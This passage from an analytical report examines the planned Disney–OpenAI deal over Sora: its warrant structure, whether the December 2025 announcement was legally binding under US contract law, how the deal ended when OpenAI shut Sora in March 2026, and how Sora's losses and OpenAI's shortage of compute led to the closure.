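People familiar with the terms told Bloomberg that the deal used warrants to align the two companies' financial incentives if Sora succeeded. Disney would give up immediate income for a possibly larger gain later. Chang and Kuo made the same case, noting that the gain could exceed a one-off fee.

This is a reasonable defence of taking a risk, but it gives weaker support to the claim about incentives. The warrants were for shares in OpenAI, whose value depended mainly on ChatGPT and the company's other models. A fall in the share price could have left Disney with nothing for the licence even if Sora was a great success, and a sharp rise could have earned Disney a lot even if hardly anyone used Sora.

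Disney's stake would have given it little financial reason to help Sora. If its characters had added $1 billion to OpenAI's value, Disney's 0.2% stake would have gained $2 million. The warrants would have added to that, but they would have given Disney much more incentive only if they covered a far larger share of the company than the stake did.

A share of Sora's revenue would have rewarded Disney much more directly for the popularity of its characters. Altman had proposed something like that to rights holders in October, although Sora was making very little money. Vesting terms tied to Sora's growth could also have helped, but no source reported any.

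The structure also concentrated Disney's risk. If OpenAI's shares had fallen 40%, Disney's $1 billion stake would have been worth $600 million, and warrants with a fixed price at the $500 billion valuation would have paid nothing. Disney would have lost money on its investment and gone unpaid for its characters, whereas a cash fee would have offset part of the loss.

Other defenders thought Disney's alternatives were worse than the critics assumed. Carline Giegerich, a vice president at the Interactive Advertising Bureau who used to work at HBO, compared the deal to HBO's futile efforts to fight mobile video with cease-and-desist letters. James Miller, an Amazon executive, told Symons' readers that Disney was "controlling the inevitable". He argued that Disney would make money from the trend, set a standard for how its characters looked in AI videos, and learn what fans wanted to do with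 them before its copyrights ran out.

Disney benefited from controlling how its characters appeared, and the brand rules it negotiated support Miller on that point. The income was less certain because the warrants might never pay off, and the press release did not promise Disney any user data. Unlicensed use was not quite as inevitable as Giegerich and Miller suggested. OpenAI had tightened its filters after Disney and others objected, so Disney could probably have kept most of its characters out of Sora by refusing a licence, even if some clips still got through.

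In *The Mouse and the Model*, Sag described the bargain more favourably. Disney would get paid and keep control, while OpenAI would get legal certainty, and in his view the two companies had "effectively priced the risk of memorization". Because that certainty was valuable to OpenAI, Disney had a reason to charge more. But the companies did not disclose the number of warrants, so nobody else could tell what the price was. This also made the deal less useful to Disney in its lawsuits as evidence of what such a licence should cost.

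## Whether the December announcement was a binding deal

The December announcement probably did not oblige Disney to invest in OpenAI, or OpenAI to keep Sora running for Disney's characters. The companies said at the time that they still had to negotiate the contracts, and there is good evidence that they never completed the transaction. But they may have privately signed an agreement to negotiate in good faith, which American courts sometimes enforce.

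### From announcement to closing

Companies usually make a large deal in stages. They start with an outline of the main terms, often called a term sheet, which may or may not be binding. Their lawyers then turn the outline into a full contract, called the definitive agreement, which the companies sign. At the closing, which can come on the day of signing or many months later, the companies confirm that they have met any remaining conditions, and money and shares change hands. Companies can announce a deal at any of these stages, so an announcement alone does not show that the deal is binding.

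Disney and OpenAI announced their deal before it was final. They began their joint press release by saying they had "reached an agreement", but several paragraphs later they made the transaction "subject to the negotiation of definitive agreements", corporate and board approvals, and customary closing conditions. A legal notice at the end listed developments beyond Disney's control that could upset its plans, and the first was "failure to enter into definitive agreements".

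The word "negotiation" suggests that the companies still had terms to settle. If they had only needed to sign finished contracts, they could have made the deal subject to "execution", the usual legal word for signing. Because "agreements" is plural, the licence, the share purchase and Disney's contract as a customer could have been separate documents, signed at different times.

By February, Disney was talking as if the licence were settled. Its *Q1 FY26 Earnings Transcript* mentions "our recently announced licensing agreement with OpenAI", and Iger told investors that Disney was getting paid for it. The lawyers may have finished the licence by then, but it is at least as likely that Disney's executives didn't repeat the conditions.

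### The evidence that the deal never closed

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the transaction never closed and no money changed hands (BusinessWorld, *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney*). One source also told Axios that no money changed hands (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*). The Financial Times, also citing two people, reported that the deal never got off the ground, and a Disney insider told Deadline that "the deal is not moving forward" (both cited in Ars Technica, *Disney cancels $1 billion OpenAI partnership amid Sora shutdown plans*).

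All these sources were anonymous, and the reporters may have spoken to some of the same people. But Disney's chief financial officer, Hugh Johnston, later supported their account on the record. In the *Q3 FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), held on 5 August, he said Disney had raised its planned share buybacks for the year from about $7 billion to at least $9 billion, mainly to use cash "set aside previously for the OpenAI deal" and money it expected from a transaction involving the television company A&E.

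Disney's accounts are consistent with this. Disney's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for the quarter that ended on 27 June, shows that it spent $540 million on acquisitions and investments over nine months, net of receipts. This doesn't rule out a $1 billion purchase, but Disney would have needed large receipts to offset it.

Disney's earlier *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the quarter that ended in December, does not mention OpenAI. It came out on 2 February, the same day that Disney promoted the licence to investors. It describes two deals that had closed by then. One combined Disney's Hulu Live TV business with Fubo, a television streaming company that Disney valued at $1.3 billion. In the other, ESPN acquired the NFL Network and other assets, worth about $3 billion.

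Disney's omission of OpenAI is only weak evidence that the deal was unfinished. The planned investment equalled about 0.5% of Disney's $202 billion in assets, so Disney might not have considered even a signed contract important enough to describe.

None of this quite settles whether the companies had signed anything binding. A definitive agreement binds both sides once they sign it, even if the closing is months away and no money has moved. The Financial Times' sources suggest that the companies never signed one, and *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026), a note from the law firm Hughes Hubbard, describes the deal as "never finalized". Traube, the lawyer it quotes, looked for a public filing of the licence and couldn't find one. The companies probably never signed the investment contract. It is less clear whether they signed the licence, given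 how Disney spoke about it in February.

Many headlines missed these distinctions. In December, Yahoo Finance's *Walt Disney (DIS) Invests $1 Billion in OpenAI Deal* treated the investment as already under way. In March, Nerdist's *Disney Pulls Out of OpenAI Deal Amid Sora Shut-Down* said that Disney was leaving the deal, as did the headline of Gizmodo's *Disney Says It Will Find Ways to Peddle Slop Elsewhere* (2026). Disney did give up the plan, but "pulls out" could suggest that it sold a stake or cancelled a finished contract. The phrase also makes it sound as if Disney acted first, when OpenAI had already decided to close Sora.

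The press release is partly to blame for the misunderstanding. Its opening bullet points said that Disney "will make a $1 billion equity investment" without mentioning any conditions, so a reader who stopped there would reasonably have thought the deal was done.

### How American courts treat unfinished deals

In the United States, companies that start negotiating generally have no duty to reach a deal, or even to keep negotiating. They can create such a duty by contract, and courts then decide how much the companies promised, based mainly on what they wrote and how they behaved. The rules differ between states.

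The weakest form is an agreement to agree, in which the parties leave an essential term to be negotiated later. Courts generally won't enforce it because they would have to invent the missing term. In 1981, for example, New York's highest court refused to enforce a shop tenant's right to renew a lease at "annual rentals to be agreed upon", since the lease gave no way to work out the rent.

At the other extreme, the parties may have settled every important point and intended to be bound immediately, with the formal contract to follow as a record. If so, either side can enforce the whole deal.

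A deal can be binding even if the press release says it is subject to a definitive agreement. In January 1984, Getty Oil announced a deal with Pennzoil that was subject to a definitive merger agreement, then sold itself to Texaco for more. A Texas jury, applying New York contract law, found that Getty had intended to be bound to Pennzoil and awarded more than $10 billion against Texaco for interfering. But the jury had much more evidence than the announcement, because Getty's board had voted for Pennzoil's terms and its main shareholders had signed a memorandum.

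A preliminary agreement can also bind the parties to negotiate the remaining terms in good faith without guaranteeing they will reach a deal. The leading case is *Teachers Insurance v. Tribune*, which Judge Pierre Leval decided in federal court in New York in 1987. Teachers, a pension and insurance company, had offered to lend the newspaper company Tribune $76 million. Its letter said Tribune's acceptance would create a binding agreement. Tribune accepted but made the loan subject to its board's approval and satisfactory final documents.

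Interest rates then fell, so Tribune could borrow more cheaply elsewhere. It refused to proceed without assurance that it could keep the loan off its balance sheet, a condition that was not in the letter. Leval held that Tribune had broken its promise. The two sides could have negotiated in good faith and still failed to agree on the open terms, but Tribune could not abandon the talks or demand conditions that conflicted with the outline. Tribune had to negotiate in good faith even though it had made the deal subject to approval and documents.

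The Delaware Supreme Court took a similar approach in *SIGA v. PharmAthene* (2013). SIGA was developing a smallpox drug, and the two companies had drafted a two-page outline of a licence, marked "Non Binding Terms". They later signed loan and merger contracts in which they promised to negotiate a licence in good faith, in line with the outline, if the merger failed. By the time it failed, the drug looked much more valuable, and SIGA demanded payments many times higher than those in the outline.

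The court held that SIGA had acted in bad faith. The outline itself was not binding, but the signed promise to negotiate based on it was. The court also ruled that PharmAthene could recover the profit it had expected from the licence if the trial judge found that the companies would have reached a deal had SIGA negotiated in good faith. A lower court later awarded PharmAthene about $113 million before interest.

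### Whether Disney had a claim

Disney and OpenAI have not published their outline of terms or said which state's law governed it, so any conclusion from these tests depends on assumptions about both.

If the outline was only an agreement to agree, Disney had no contract claim when OpenAI closed Sora, and OpenAI could not have made Disney invest. The press release supports this reading, because the companies said in it that they still had to negotiate. Disney could have argued instead that it had spent money relying on a clear promise, since courts sometimes protect that kind of reliance even without a contract. It would have had trouble showing the promise was clear, because its own announcement listed so many conditions.

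Disney would have had a much stronger claim if the companies had settled all the main terms and meant to be bound immediately. Reports about the valuation, the warrants and the brand rules suggest that some of the terms were quite advanced. BusinessWorld reported that Disney and OpenAI staff were working together on a Sora project the evening before the closure became public, and courts treat such early performance as some evidence of a binding deal. But a public statement that the contracts still needed negotiation and board approval is hard to reconcile with an intention to be bound immediately.

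Even a binding licence would not necessarily have required OpenAI to keep Sora open, because a licence holder often has no duty to use the licence. Disney would have needed a further promise, such as a minimum payment or a commitment to run the service for three years. OpenAI could still have sold Disney the shares after closing Sora, but any obligation to do so would have depended on whether the outline tied the share purchase to the licence.

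Disney's most promising argument would have been that OpenAI breached a duty to negotiate in good faith, if the companies had signed an agreement that included one. Tribune lost even though it also had business reasons for changing its mind. But Tribune and SIGA both tried to get better terms from the same partner, whereas OpenAI was ending Sora for everybody. In *SIGA*, the Delaware court described bad faith as a conscious wrong, not just poor judgement, and a decision to stop running an expensive product would be hard to fit into that definition.

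OpenAI's conduct before the decision could have mattered more. Traube suggested that OpenAI might have deliberately slowed the investment paperwork once a shutdown seemed likely. He had no evidence for this, and he also mentioned difficulties with the deal's structure as another possible sign of trouble. But if OpenAI owed Disney good-faith negotiations, stalling in secret would look worse than closing Sora. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI executives had been debating Sora's future for some time, but that doesn't mean they had already decided to close it.

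The choice of state law could have greatly affected how much Disney could recover. If OpenAI's share price had risen 40% above the price in the outline, Disney would have lost a $400 million gain on a $1 billion purchase. Under the *SIGA* rule, it could have sought that sum by proving that the companies would otherwise have completed the deal. New York and California courts have generally limited damages for a broken promise to negotiate to what the other side spent in reliance on it. For Disney, that might have been little more than the cost of its lawyers and the staff who prepared for the launch. Both companies have their headquarters in California, but they could have chosen another state's law.

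Traube thought OpenAI was not obliged to warn Disney before closing Sora. He suggested that possible friction in the negotiations might have made OpenAI less willing to give notice, "especially when they weren't obligated to". This is a sensible reading of the public record, since a duty to give notice would normally appear in a signed contract. But Traube was inferring this, as he had not seen the licence and said he was assuming it was a "very, very light kind of agreement".

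The reports from Reuters and Axios and the Hughes Hubbard note do not mention a lawsuit, a settlement or a break fee, a payment some contracts require from a party that abandons a deal. A break fee would usually appear in a definitive agreement, so Disney probably had no right to one if the companies never signed such an agreement. Disney also had a commercial reason to avoid a dispute, because the two companies were still discussing other ways to work together or invest, according to one of Reuters' sources.

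## How the deal ended in March 2026 and what each company said

OpenAI ended the plan by closing Sora, and Disney then chose not to invest. Disney's project team heard about the closure on the evening of Monday 23 March, and OpenAI announced it the next day. Both companies stayed polite in public, and for some weeks they kept discussing other ways to work together.

### The weeks before the closure

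In early February Iger was still telling investors that Sora videos would come to Disney+, probably within the financial year. OpenAI kept improving Sora until days before the announcement. On 12 March, according to TechInformed, it expanded the Sora API so that developers could make longer videos, extend existing ones, submit requests in batches and get sharper pictures from the Pro model. A week later it added a video editor to the app and website. On 23 March, the day before the announcement, it published a blog post about Sora's safety standards.

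OpenAI had also withdrawn the original Sora for American users on 13 March, but that was probably routine, since Sora 2 had replaced it.

These updates help explain why Disney was unprepared, since anyone there who followed Sora's releases in March would have seen a product that OpenAI was still spending money on. They don't prove that OpenAI decided suddenly. Engineers had presumably been working on the editor for a while, and executives considering closing a product don't always tell the people who build it. The news surprised some members of the Sora team despite the long debate among OpenAI's leaders.

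### 23 and 24 March

On Monday evening, Disney and OpenAI staff met to work on a Sora-related project that Reuters did not identify. Thirty minutes after the meeting, Disney's team learned that OpenAI was dropping Sora altogether.

OpenAI told its staff on Tuesday. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says it's pulling the plug on Sora* (2026) describes an email in which Altman wrote that the company would wind down every product that used its video models. These were the consumer app, the developer version and the video functions in ChatGPT. Axios reported that employees heard the news at a meeting, along with several other changes, including which executives would oversee safety and security. Altman may well have both sent the email and told staff at the meeting.

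The Sora team posted a farewell on X the same day. By 2:31 p.m. Pacific time, Bloomberg Law had published a story in which OpenAI said it and Disney were also winding down their partnership.

Alex Weprin covered Disney's side in The Hollywood Reporter article *Disney Exits OpenAI Deal After AI Giant Shutters Sora*. According to Futurism's *Mouse Money*, his source was an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said Disney had pulled out of the licensing agreement. Gizmodo took the article to mean that Sora's closure ended the deal. Weprin also obtained a statement from a Disney spokesperson.

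Altman's email ruled out video in ChatGPT, and he later confirmed that OpenAI had discussed the feature and decided against it, according to iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026). The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* noted that news reports had conflicted, with The Hollywood Reporter writing that OpenAI still planned to add Sora to ChatGPT as a video feature and The Information writing that OpenAI had shelved the idea. The decision mattered to Disney because the feature could have given its characters another place to appear.

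### The closing dates for the app and the API

OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April, 33 days after the announcement. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the company urged users to export their videos and warned that it would eventually delete everything left behind. Users could spend leftover Sora credits on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

Outside developers got much longer, until 24 September, which OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of the models it is retiring, gives as the closing date for the video API and the Sora 2 models. OpenAI says it notified developers on 24 March, but Axios reported that day that the company had yet to announce an exact timeline. OpenAI may have added the closing date to the list a little later.

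The six months' notice was probably standard policy and not a sign of second thoughts, since OpenAI promises at least that much for generally available models. OpenAI suggests replacements for most of the models on the list, but not for the Sora models.

The Sora model formally remained available through its API for half a year after the Disney deal ended. Disney could perhaps have used the API to put a few Sora videos on Disney+ before October, roughly when Iger had hoped to launch the feature. But it would have been building on a service that was about to shut down, and it would still have needed to finish its contracts with OpenAI, which had lost interest in the product.

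### How much notice Disney had

There are three accounts of when Disney found out. In the best known, from Reuters, Disney's team heard 30 minutes after Monday's meeting ended. OpenAI went public on Tuesday, so the people in that meeting knew at least overnight before the announcement, not just 30 minutes.

The Wall Street Journal reported that many Disney executives learned of the decision less than an hour before the announcement. Altman said he had told Iger and D'Amaro himself. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* calls this "a heads up prior to the decision", and Ace's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Felt ‘Terrible’ Telling Josh D’Amaro About Sora Shutdown* describes it as a phone call to D'Amaro.

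All three accounts can be true, because they concern different people. Altman could have called the two most senior men first. The project team could then have heard on Monday evening, perhaps because Disney's leaders had only just found out. Most other executives could have heard on Tuesday, shortly before everyone else.

Altman probably called D'Amaro, Disney's chief executive, after OpenAI had made its decision about Sora but before it told the public. According to TheWrap, the call came "prior to the decision". That is possible, and would mean D'Amaro knew Sora was in danger while his staff continued working on the joint project. But Altman recalled D'Amaro replying "I get it", which sounds more like a response to a decision than to a possibility.

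The reports don't give a date for the call. Altman referred to D'Amaro as the new chief executive, which fits a call after the handover on 18 March, although he could have been using the title in hindsight. If the call did come after the handover, even D'Amaro had less than a week's warning, and possibly only a few hours.

None of this evidence is strong. Reuters attributed its account of the Monday meeting to one anonymous person, and Fortune (2026) repeated that account two days later without adding another source. Altman spoke on the record, but he had an obvious interest in showing that he had treated a partner decently.

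Reuters reported that some of OpenAI's own Sora staff did not learn of the closure until Tuesday morning, several hours after Disney's team. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI set out to mislead Disney, because the OpenAI employees in Monday's meeting may have known no more than the people from Disney. However, their bosses knew that a closure was at least likely and let the meeting go ahead.

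### The statements side by side

OpenAI edited its farewell post after publishing it. TheWrap quoted the original, and PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026) reproduced the edited version. The table shows both versions alongside the other main remarks about the closure.

| Date | Who | Words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | OpenAI's Sora team, original post | "We're saying goodbye to Sora" | TheWrap |
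| 24 March | OpenAI's Sora team, edited post | "We're saying goodbye to the Sora app" | PetaPixel |
| 24 March | A Disney spokesperson | "we respect OpenAI's decision to exit the video generation business" | Ace |
| March | An anonymous person familiar with the matter | "It was a big rug-pull" | BusinessWorld |
| 2 April | Altman, on his conversation with D'Amaro | "I felt, like, terrible" | Ace |
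| 2 April | D'Amaro, as quoted by Altman | "I get it" | TheWrap |

The original wording of OpenAI's post was closer to what the company had decided than the edited version. The rest of the post promised a timeline for closing the API as well as the app, and Altman's email to staff covered every product built on the video models. Both details weigh against The Decoder's sensible guess, based on the edit, that the video model might survive. OpenAI may have narrowed the wording because the research team was staying on to work on simulating the physical world, or because it wanted to leave room to return to video.

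In its statement, Disney attributed the decision to OpenAI and treated their joint work as finished, thanking OpenAI for a "constructive collaboration" and for what Disney had learned from it. Disney did not mention the $1 billion, the licence, the warrants or how late it had heard the news. It also did not say outright that the deal was over, although TheWrap reported that Disney had confirmed this.

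Disney had good reasons not to complain publicly. It was still talking to OpenAI and probably had no finished contract to enforce. A quarrel in D'Amaro's first week as chief executive would also have drawn attention to how little Disney had known about OpenAI's plans.

Disney's phrase "exit the video generation business" goes further than OpenAI's edited post. It also suited Disney, because a partner's complete withdrawal from video left little of the deal to save. The phrase may have been too final, since Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told CNBC that the decision was "not a 'never'", according to The Decoder. Later in the year, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company intended to bring Sora back.

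In the second half of the statement, Disney said it would "continue to engage with AI platforms" that respected intellectual property and creators' rights. The plural "platforms" left it free to approach OpenAI's competitors, which the planned year of exclusivity would have prevented. News organisations often printed only half of the statement, so readers got different impressions. Axios quoted the thanks and the plans for the future, while Reuters quoted the line about respecting OpenAI's decision.

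"Rug-pull" is a much harsher term, taken from cryptocurrency, where it usually means that the people behind a project abandon it and keep the investors' money. OpenAI had not taken any of Disney's money, so only the shock is comparable. Reuters did not say whether the speaker worked for Disney, but the remark suggests that someone close to the project was much angrier than Disney's statement implied.

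Altman gave his first interview since the closure to the journalist Laurie Segall for her podcast *Mostly Human*. He said "I felt terrible" while describing his conversation with D'Amaro, though Business Today's *“I felt terrible…,” said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora* (2026) tied the remark to the closure. He was sorry to have disappointed a partner but did not suggest that he regretted the decision. He called it a tough choice about resources, in which "a lot of good things get caught up" because something else matters more.

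D'Amaro's reaction is known mainly from Altman's account. On Disney's investor call in May, D'Amaro said the company was exploring several kinds of short video, especially for younger viewers, according to DoNews' *奥特曼没实现的迪士尼梦，被张一鸣做了* (2026), a Chinese column. Iger had promoted the Sora plan in February with much the same aim. In August, Hugh Johnston, the finance chief, mentioned the OpenAI deal to investors.

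### Who ended the deal

Accounts differ on who ended the deal. The Hollywood Reporter wrote in its headline that Disney had left it, while Business Today wrote that OpenAI had to end it. OpenAI said both companies were winding down the partnership.

OpenAI effectively ended the deal by closing the product that the licence was mainly for, while Disney's staff were still working on a joint project. Both companies treated the closure as OpenAI's choice, Disney in its statement and Altman in his apology. Altman probably would not have talked about disappointing Disney if Disney had already withdrawn.

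Disney itself chose to give up the investment, according to the person who spoke to TheWrap. The December plan also covered still images made with ChatGPT Images, which OpenAI kept, so Disney could in principle have licensed its characters for pictures alone, bought the shares and become a customer as planned. But Iger had sold the deal to investors largely as a way to get short videos onto Disney+, and a licence for still pictures probably did not seem worth $1 billion. Since the investment contract was probably unfinished, Disney could stop negotiating.

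Disney may also have been less upset than the word "rug-pull" implies. TheWrap's analysis called Sora a stepchild that neither company "really wanted" and claimed that neither was upset. Fortune described Disney's executives as shocked, but they could have been shocked by the timing and still relieved by the result. D'Amaro had inherited the plan from Iger, and "I get it" would fit either shock or relief. Still, nobody has reported that Disney was trying to leave the deal before 23 March.

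### The talks about another partnership

The talks that Reuters' source had described in March continued into April. On 2 April Altman said OpenAI was working hard with Disney to "find a world where they can still do something amazing", but he did not say what that might be.

TheWrap's source said more specifically that the companies were re-evaluating Disney's plans to become an OpenAI customer. Those plans were the easiest part of the deal to keep, since neither ChatGPT nor most uses of the API depended on Sora.

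The investment was harder to revive. In February, as TheWrap noted, OpenAI had announced $110 billion of new funding, including $50 billion from Amazon, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. It had little need for another $1 billion from Disney and little reason to keep offering shares at December's valuation of $500 billion. Disney would have been paying more for a stake much less connected to its own business.

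The talks do not seem to have produced a new deal. Disney's decision to spend the money on share buybacks suggests that by August it had stopped expecting to invest. In November it announced a partnership with Adobe to work on generative models tailored to Disney's own properties (Manfredi, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*).

Disney may still have become an ordinary OpenAI customer, because companies often buy software without announcing it. If OpenAI brings Sora back, the companies could also revive the character licence, though Disney would presumably ask for a firmer promise to keep the service running.

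## Why Disney's money and characters did not keep Sora open

OpenAI closed Sora mainly because it wanted the chips for products it expected to earn more, such as coding tools. Sora was also losing users and money, which made it easier to give up. Disney's $1 billion would not have changed much, because OpenAI could have spent it on anything and needed chips more than cash.

*The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*, by Wall Street Journal reporters Jin and Toonkel (2026), is the fullest account of the decision. It relies partly on unnamed sources, but OpenAI's leaders have confirmed its central point, the shortage of compute, on the record.

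### Falling use

Sora had about a million users worldwide at its peak, soon after launch, and fewer than 500,000 some months later. Jin and Toonkel took these figures from Similarweb, which estimates app and website traffic. They did not say whether the users were daily or monthly, but DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* calls them daily users. That is almost certainly right, since Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) gives a much larger number of monthly users in March, 4.7 million, from another research firm, Sensor Tower. If both firms were roughly right, only about one in ten of Sora's monthly users opened it on a typical day.

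Downloads peaked later, in November. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* gives monthly estimates from the research firm Appfigures: 2.5 million downloads in October, 3.2 million in November, 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January. The launch of an Android version probably contributed to November's rise. Downloads measure new users, so a fall doesn't prove that existing users left, but the Similarweb figures suggest that many did.

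Sora's videos also began to spread less widely on other sites. In the first half of December, Sherwood News found only 20 YouTube videos with a Sora hashtag that had reached a million views. Some popular accounts that reposted Sora clips had stopped uploading after a few weeks.

These are all outside estimates, and OpenAI has better data. But the evidence of a steep decline is fairly strong, because Similarweb and Appfigures measured different things and both found one.

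### Sora's losses

A person familiar with the matter told Jin and Toonkel that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day. Other outlets repeated the figure, including The Decoder in *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, but it all comes from that one person. Jin and Toonkel did not say which months the figure covers, or whether it includes the costs of staff and training new models.

OpenAI's executives had admitted months earlier that Sora's costs were a problem. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that "there is no ad model" that could cover the cost of all the clips people were making for a few friends (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*). At the end of that month, Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, wrote on X that the economics were "completely unsustainable", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sora decision is all about AI compute* (2026).

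Users spent little in the app. TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s Sora app is struggling after its stellar launch* reported in January that they had spent $1.4 million since its launch, less than a day and a half of losses at the Journal's rate. Their spending fell from $540,000 in December to $367,000 in January. Sora's total income was higher because most of it came from ChatGPT subscriptions, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

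With fewer than 500,000 daily users, a loss of $1 million a day comes to more than $2 per user per day, or over $60 a month. ChatGPT's basic paid plan, which included Sora, cost $20 a month.

### The $15 million estimate

A much higher figure of $15 million a day also circulated. It came from Forbes, which published it in November 2025 as an estimate of what OpenAI might be spending to generate videos. Forbes took an analyst's estimate that a ten-second clip cost OpenAI about $1.30, and multiplied it by its own estimate of the number of clips:

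11.3 million clips a day × $1.30 ≈ $15 million a day

The number of clips is the weak part of the estimate. If Sora had a million daily users at its peak, the estimate would require an average of 11 clips a day per user, counting those who only watched. Altman told Stratechery that 30-something percent of active users were making videos in the first few days. If 300,000 people each made ten clips a day, the daily cost would have been about $4 million.

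The same method gives a much lower figure for early 2026. If Sora had 500,000 daily users, and 30% of them made the free maximum of about five clips a day, they would have made 750,000 clips a day at a cost of just under $1 million. This estimate is rough because it leaves out paying subscribers and API customers, and the share of users who made videos may have changed. Still, it suggests that the Journal's figure is about the right size and that Forbes's was probably too high even for the peak.

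### How long $1 billion would have lasted

| | Wall Street Journal figure | Forbes figure |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Sora's loss, after any income | Cost of generating videos, before any income |
| Evidence | One unnamed person | Estimated cost per clip × estimated number of clips |
| Amount per day | About $1 million | About $15 million |
| Time to use up $1 billion | 1,000 days | 67 days |
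| Total over three years | $1.1 billion | $16.4 billion |

At the Journal's rate, Disney's $1 billion would have run out about three months before the end of the three-year (1,095-day) character licence. This comparison misleadingly suggests that Disney could nearly have paid for Sora by itself.

Disney's press release (2025) described the $1 billion as an equity investment in OpenAI. Money a company raises by selling shares belongs to the whole company and is not income for any one product. The investment would therefore not have reduced Sora's losses, and OpenAI could have spent the money on other products, such as coding tools.

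OpenAI could also replace the money on better terms. At February's higher valuation, $1 billion bought 0.14% of the company, compared with the 0.2% that Disney was to receive.

Disney's spending as a customer would have helped Sora more directly. Jin and Toonkel reported that OpenAI had begun testing a version of Sora for businesses, which Disney expected to introduce as soon as the spring. Selected Disney executives would have used it for work ranging from marketing campaigns to special effects, without giving OpenAI access to the material. OpenAI was weeks away from being able to license such tools to Hollywood studios. But to offset a loss of $1 million a day, Disney and other customers would have had to pay $365 million a year more than it cost to serve them. That is a very large amount for a new tool to bring in, though no source gives a price for the business version.

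### Chips and opportunity cost

The bigger problem with the 1,000-day sum is that it leaves out the opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use OpenAI could have made of the chips. A chip that is generating a video cannot be used to write software for a paying business at the same time.

Suppose, hypothetically, that Sora's chips cost $1.2 million a day to run and Sora earned $200,000 a day, for a loss of $1 million. Suppose the same chips could have earned $3 million a day from coding customers, for a profit of $1.8 million. Even if Disney had covered Sora's entire loss, OpenAI would have made $1.8 million a day more by closing Sora and switching the chips to coding. Disney would have had to pay $2.8 million a day to make keeping Sora open as profitable as switching, and at that rate $1 billion would have lasted less than a year.

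This argument depends on chips being scarce. If OpenAI could have bought as many as it wanted, it could have kept Sora and expanded its coding tools too. Business Insider reported that usage on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many AI models, had more than tripled in two and a half months. Meanwhile, local opposition, limited energy and shortages of parts such as memory chips were slowing data centre construction. OpenAI had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to chips and data centres and still didn't have enough, so another $1 billion would not have solved the shortage quickly.

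Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the clearest on-the-record explanation for Sora's closure when Alex Kantrowitz interviewed him (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). He said OpenAI's two top priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that could solve hard problems, and that it would not have enough compute even for those. He also called the Sora models "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and said pursuing both was very hard. OpenAI kept its popular image generator because it was based on GPT.

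In early 2026 OpenAI was also weeks from finishing a new model code-named Spud, according to Jin and Toonkel, and needed more compute for the coding and business products that would run on it. Brockman described Spud as a new base model that drew on about two years of research. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* adds that OpenAI had reportedly moved Sora's computing resources to Spud before announcing the closure.

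Some employees had questioned Sora's share of the chips long before that. Jin and Toonkel reported that OpenAI's researchers could see each team's share on an internal dashboard. Some were surprised by how many chips Sora got, since video made little money and did nothing to improve the language models.

Altman had been more relaxed about capacity in October. When Stratechery's interviewer brought up his old complaint that OpenAI spread its capacity too thinly, Altman replied, "We're getting a lot more capacity!" According to TheWrap, he told the *Mostly Human* podcast after the closure that three or six months earlier he had not expected the next models to be so important. He compared closing Sora to OpenAI's decision, around the time of GPT-3, to shut down robotics and other projects that were going well. If his account is accurate, OpenAI could have meant what it promised Disney in December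 and changed its mind over the winter.

Altman and Brockman had a reason to stress compute, because saying they gave up Sora for something better is less embarrassing than admitting that people were losing interest in it. But the two explanations are compatible, since OpenAI would have found it harder to take chips away from Sora if the app had still been growing and its users had been paying for it.

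### The cancelled video model

Sora's researchers were also about to start training a model that would have generated videos inside ChatGPT. According to Jin and Toonkel, training a video model costs far more than training a language model because it has to learn how whole scenes move. OpenAI worked out the cost and cancelled the training run. Jin and Toonkel did not publish the amount or name a source for this account, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the shortage of compute. OpenAI did, however, drop its plans for video in ChatGPT.

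Without a new model, Sora would have fallen further behind its competitors. Around the time of the closure, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's best video model, Sora 2 Pro, 19th, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. Plenty of people still wanted to make AI videos, as Kling's app had 7.8 million monthly users in March, according to Bloomberg. Keeping Sora competitive for the three years of Disney's licence would probably have required at least one more major model, and the loss of $1 million a day may not include the cost of developing it.

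### Anthropic, Google and the stock market listing

Jin and Toonkel wrote that OpenAI was falling behind Anthropic, whose coding tool Claude Code had won over many software engineers, while Google's Gemini was becoming popular with consumers. Brockman admitted to Kantrowitz that OpenAI had been behind on making its coding tools work with real companies' software, though he thought it had since caught up. In March Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told employees to pause all "side quests" and focus on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

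Competition does not fully explain the closure, because Google and xAI continued to work on video, as The Information noted. Google could more easily support both video and coding. Pressure from Anthropic mattered to OpenAI mostly because it raised the value of using its chips for coding.

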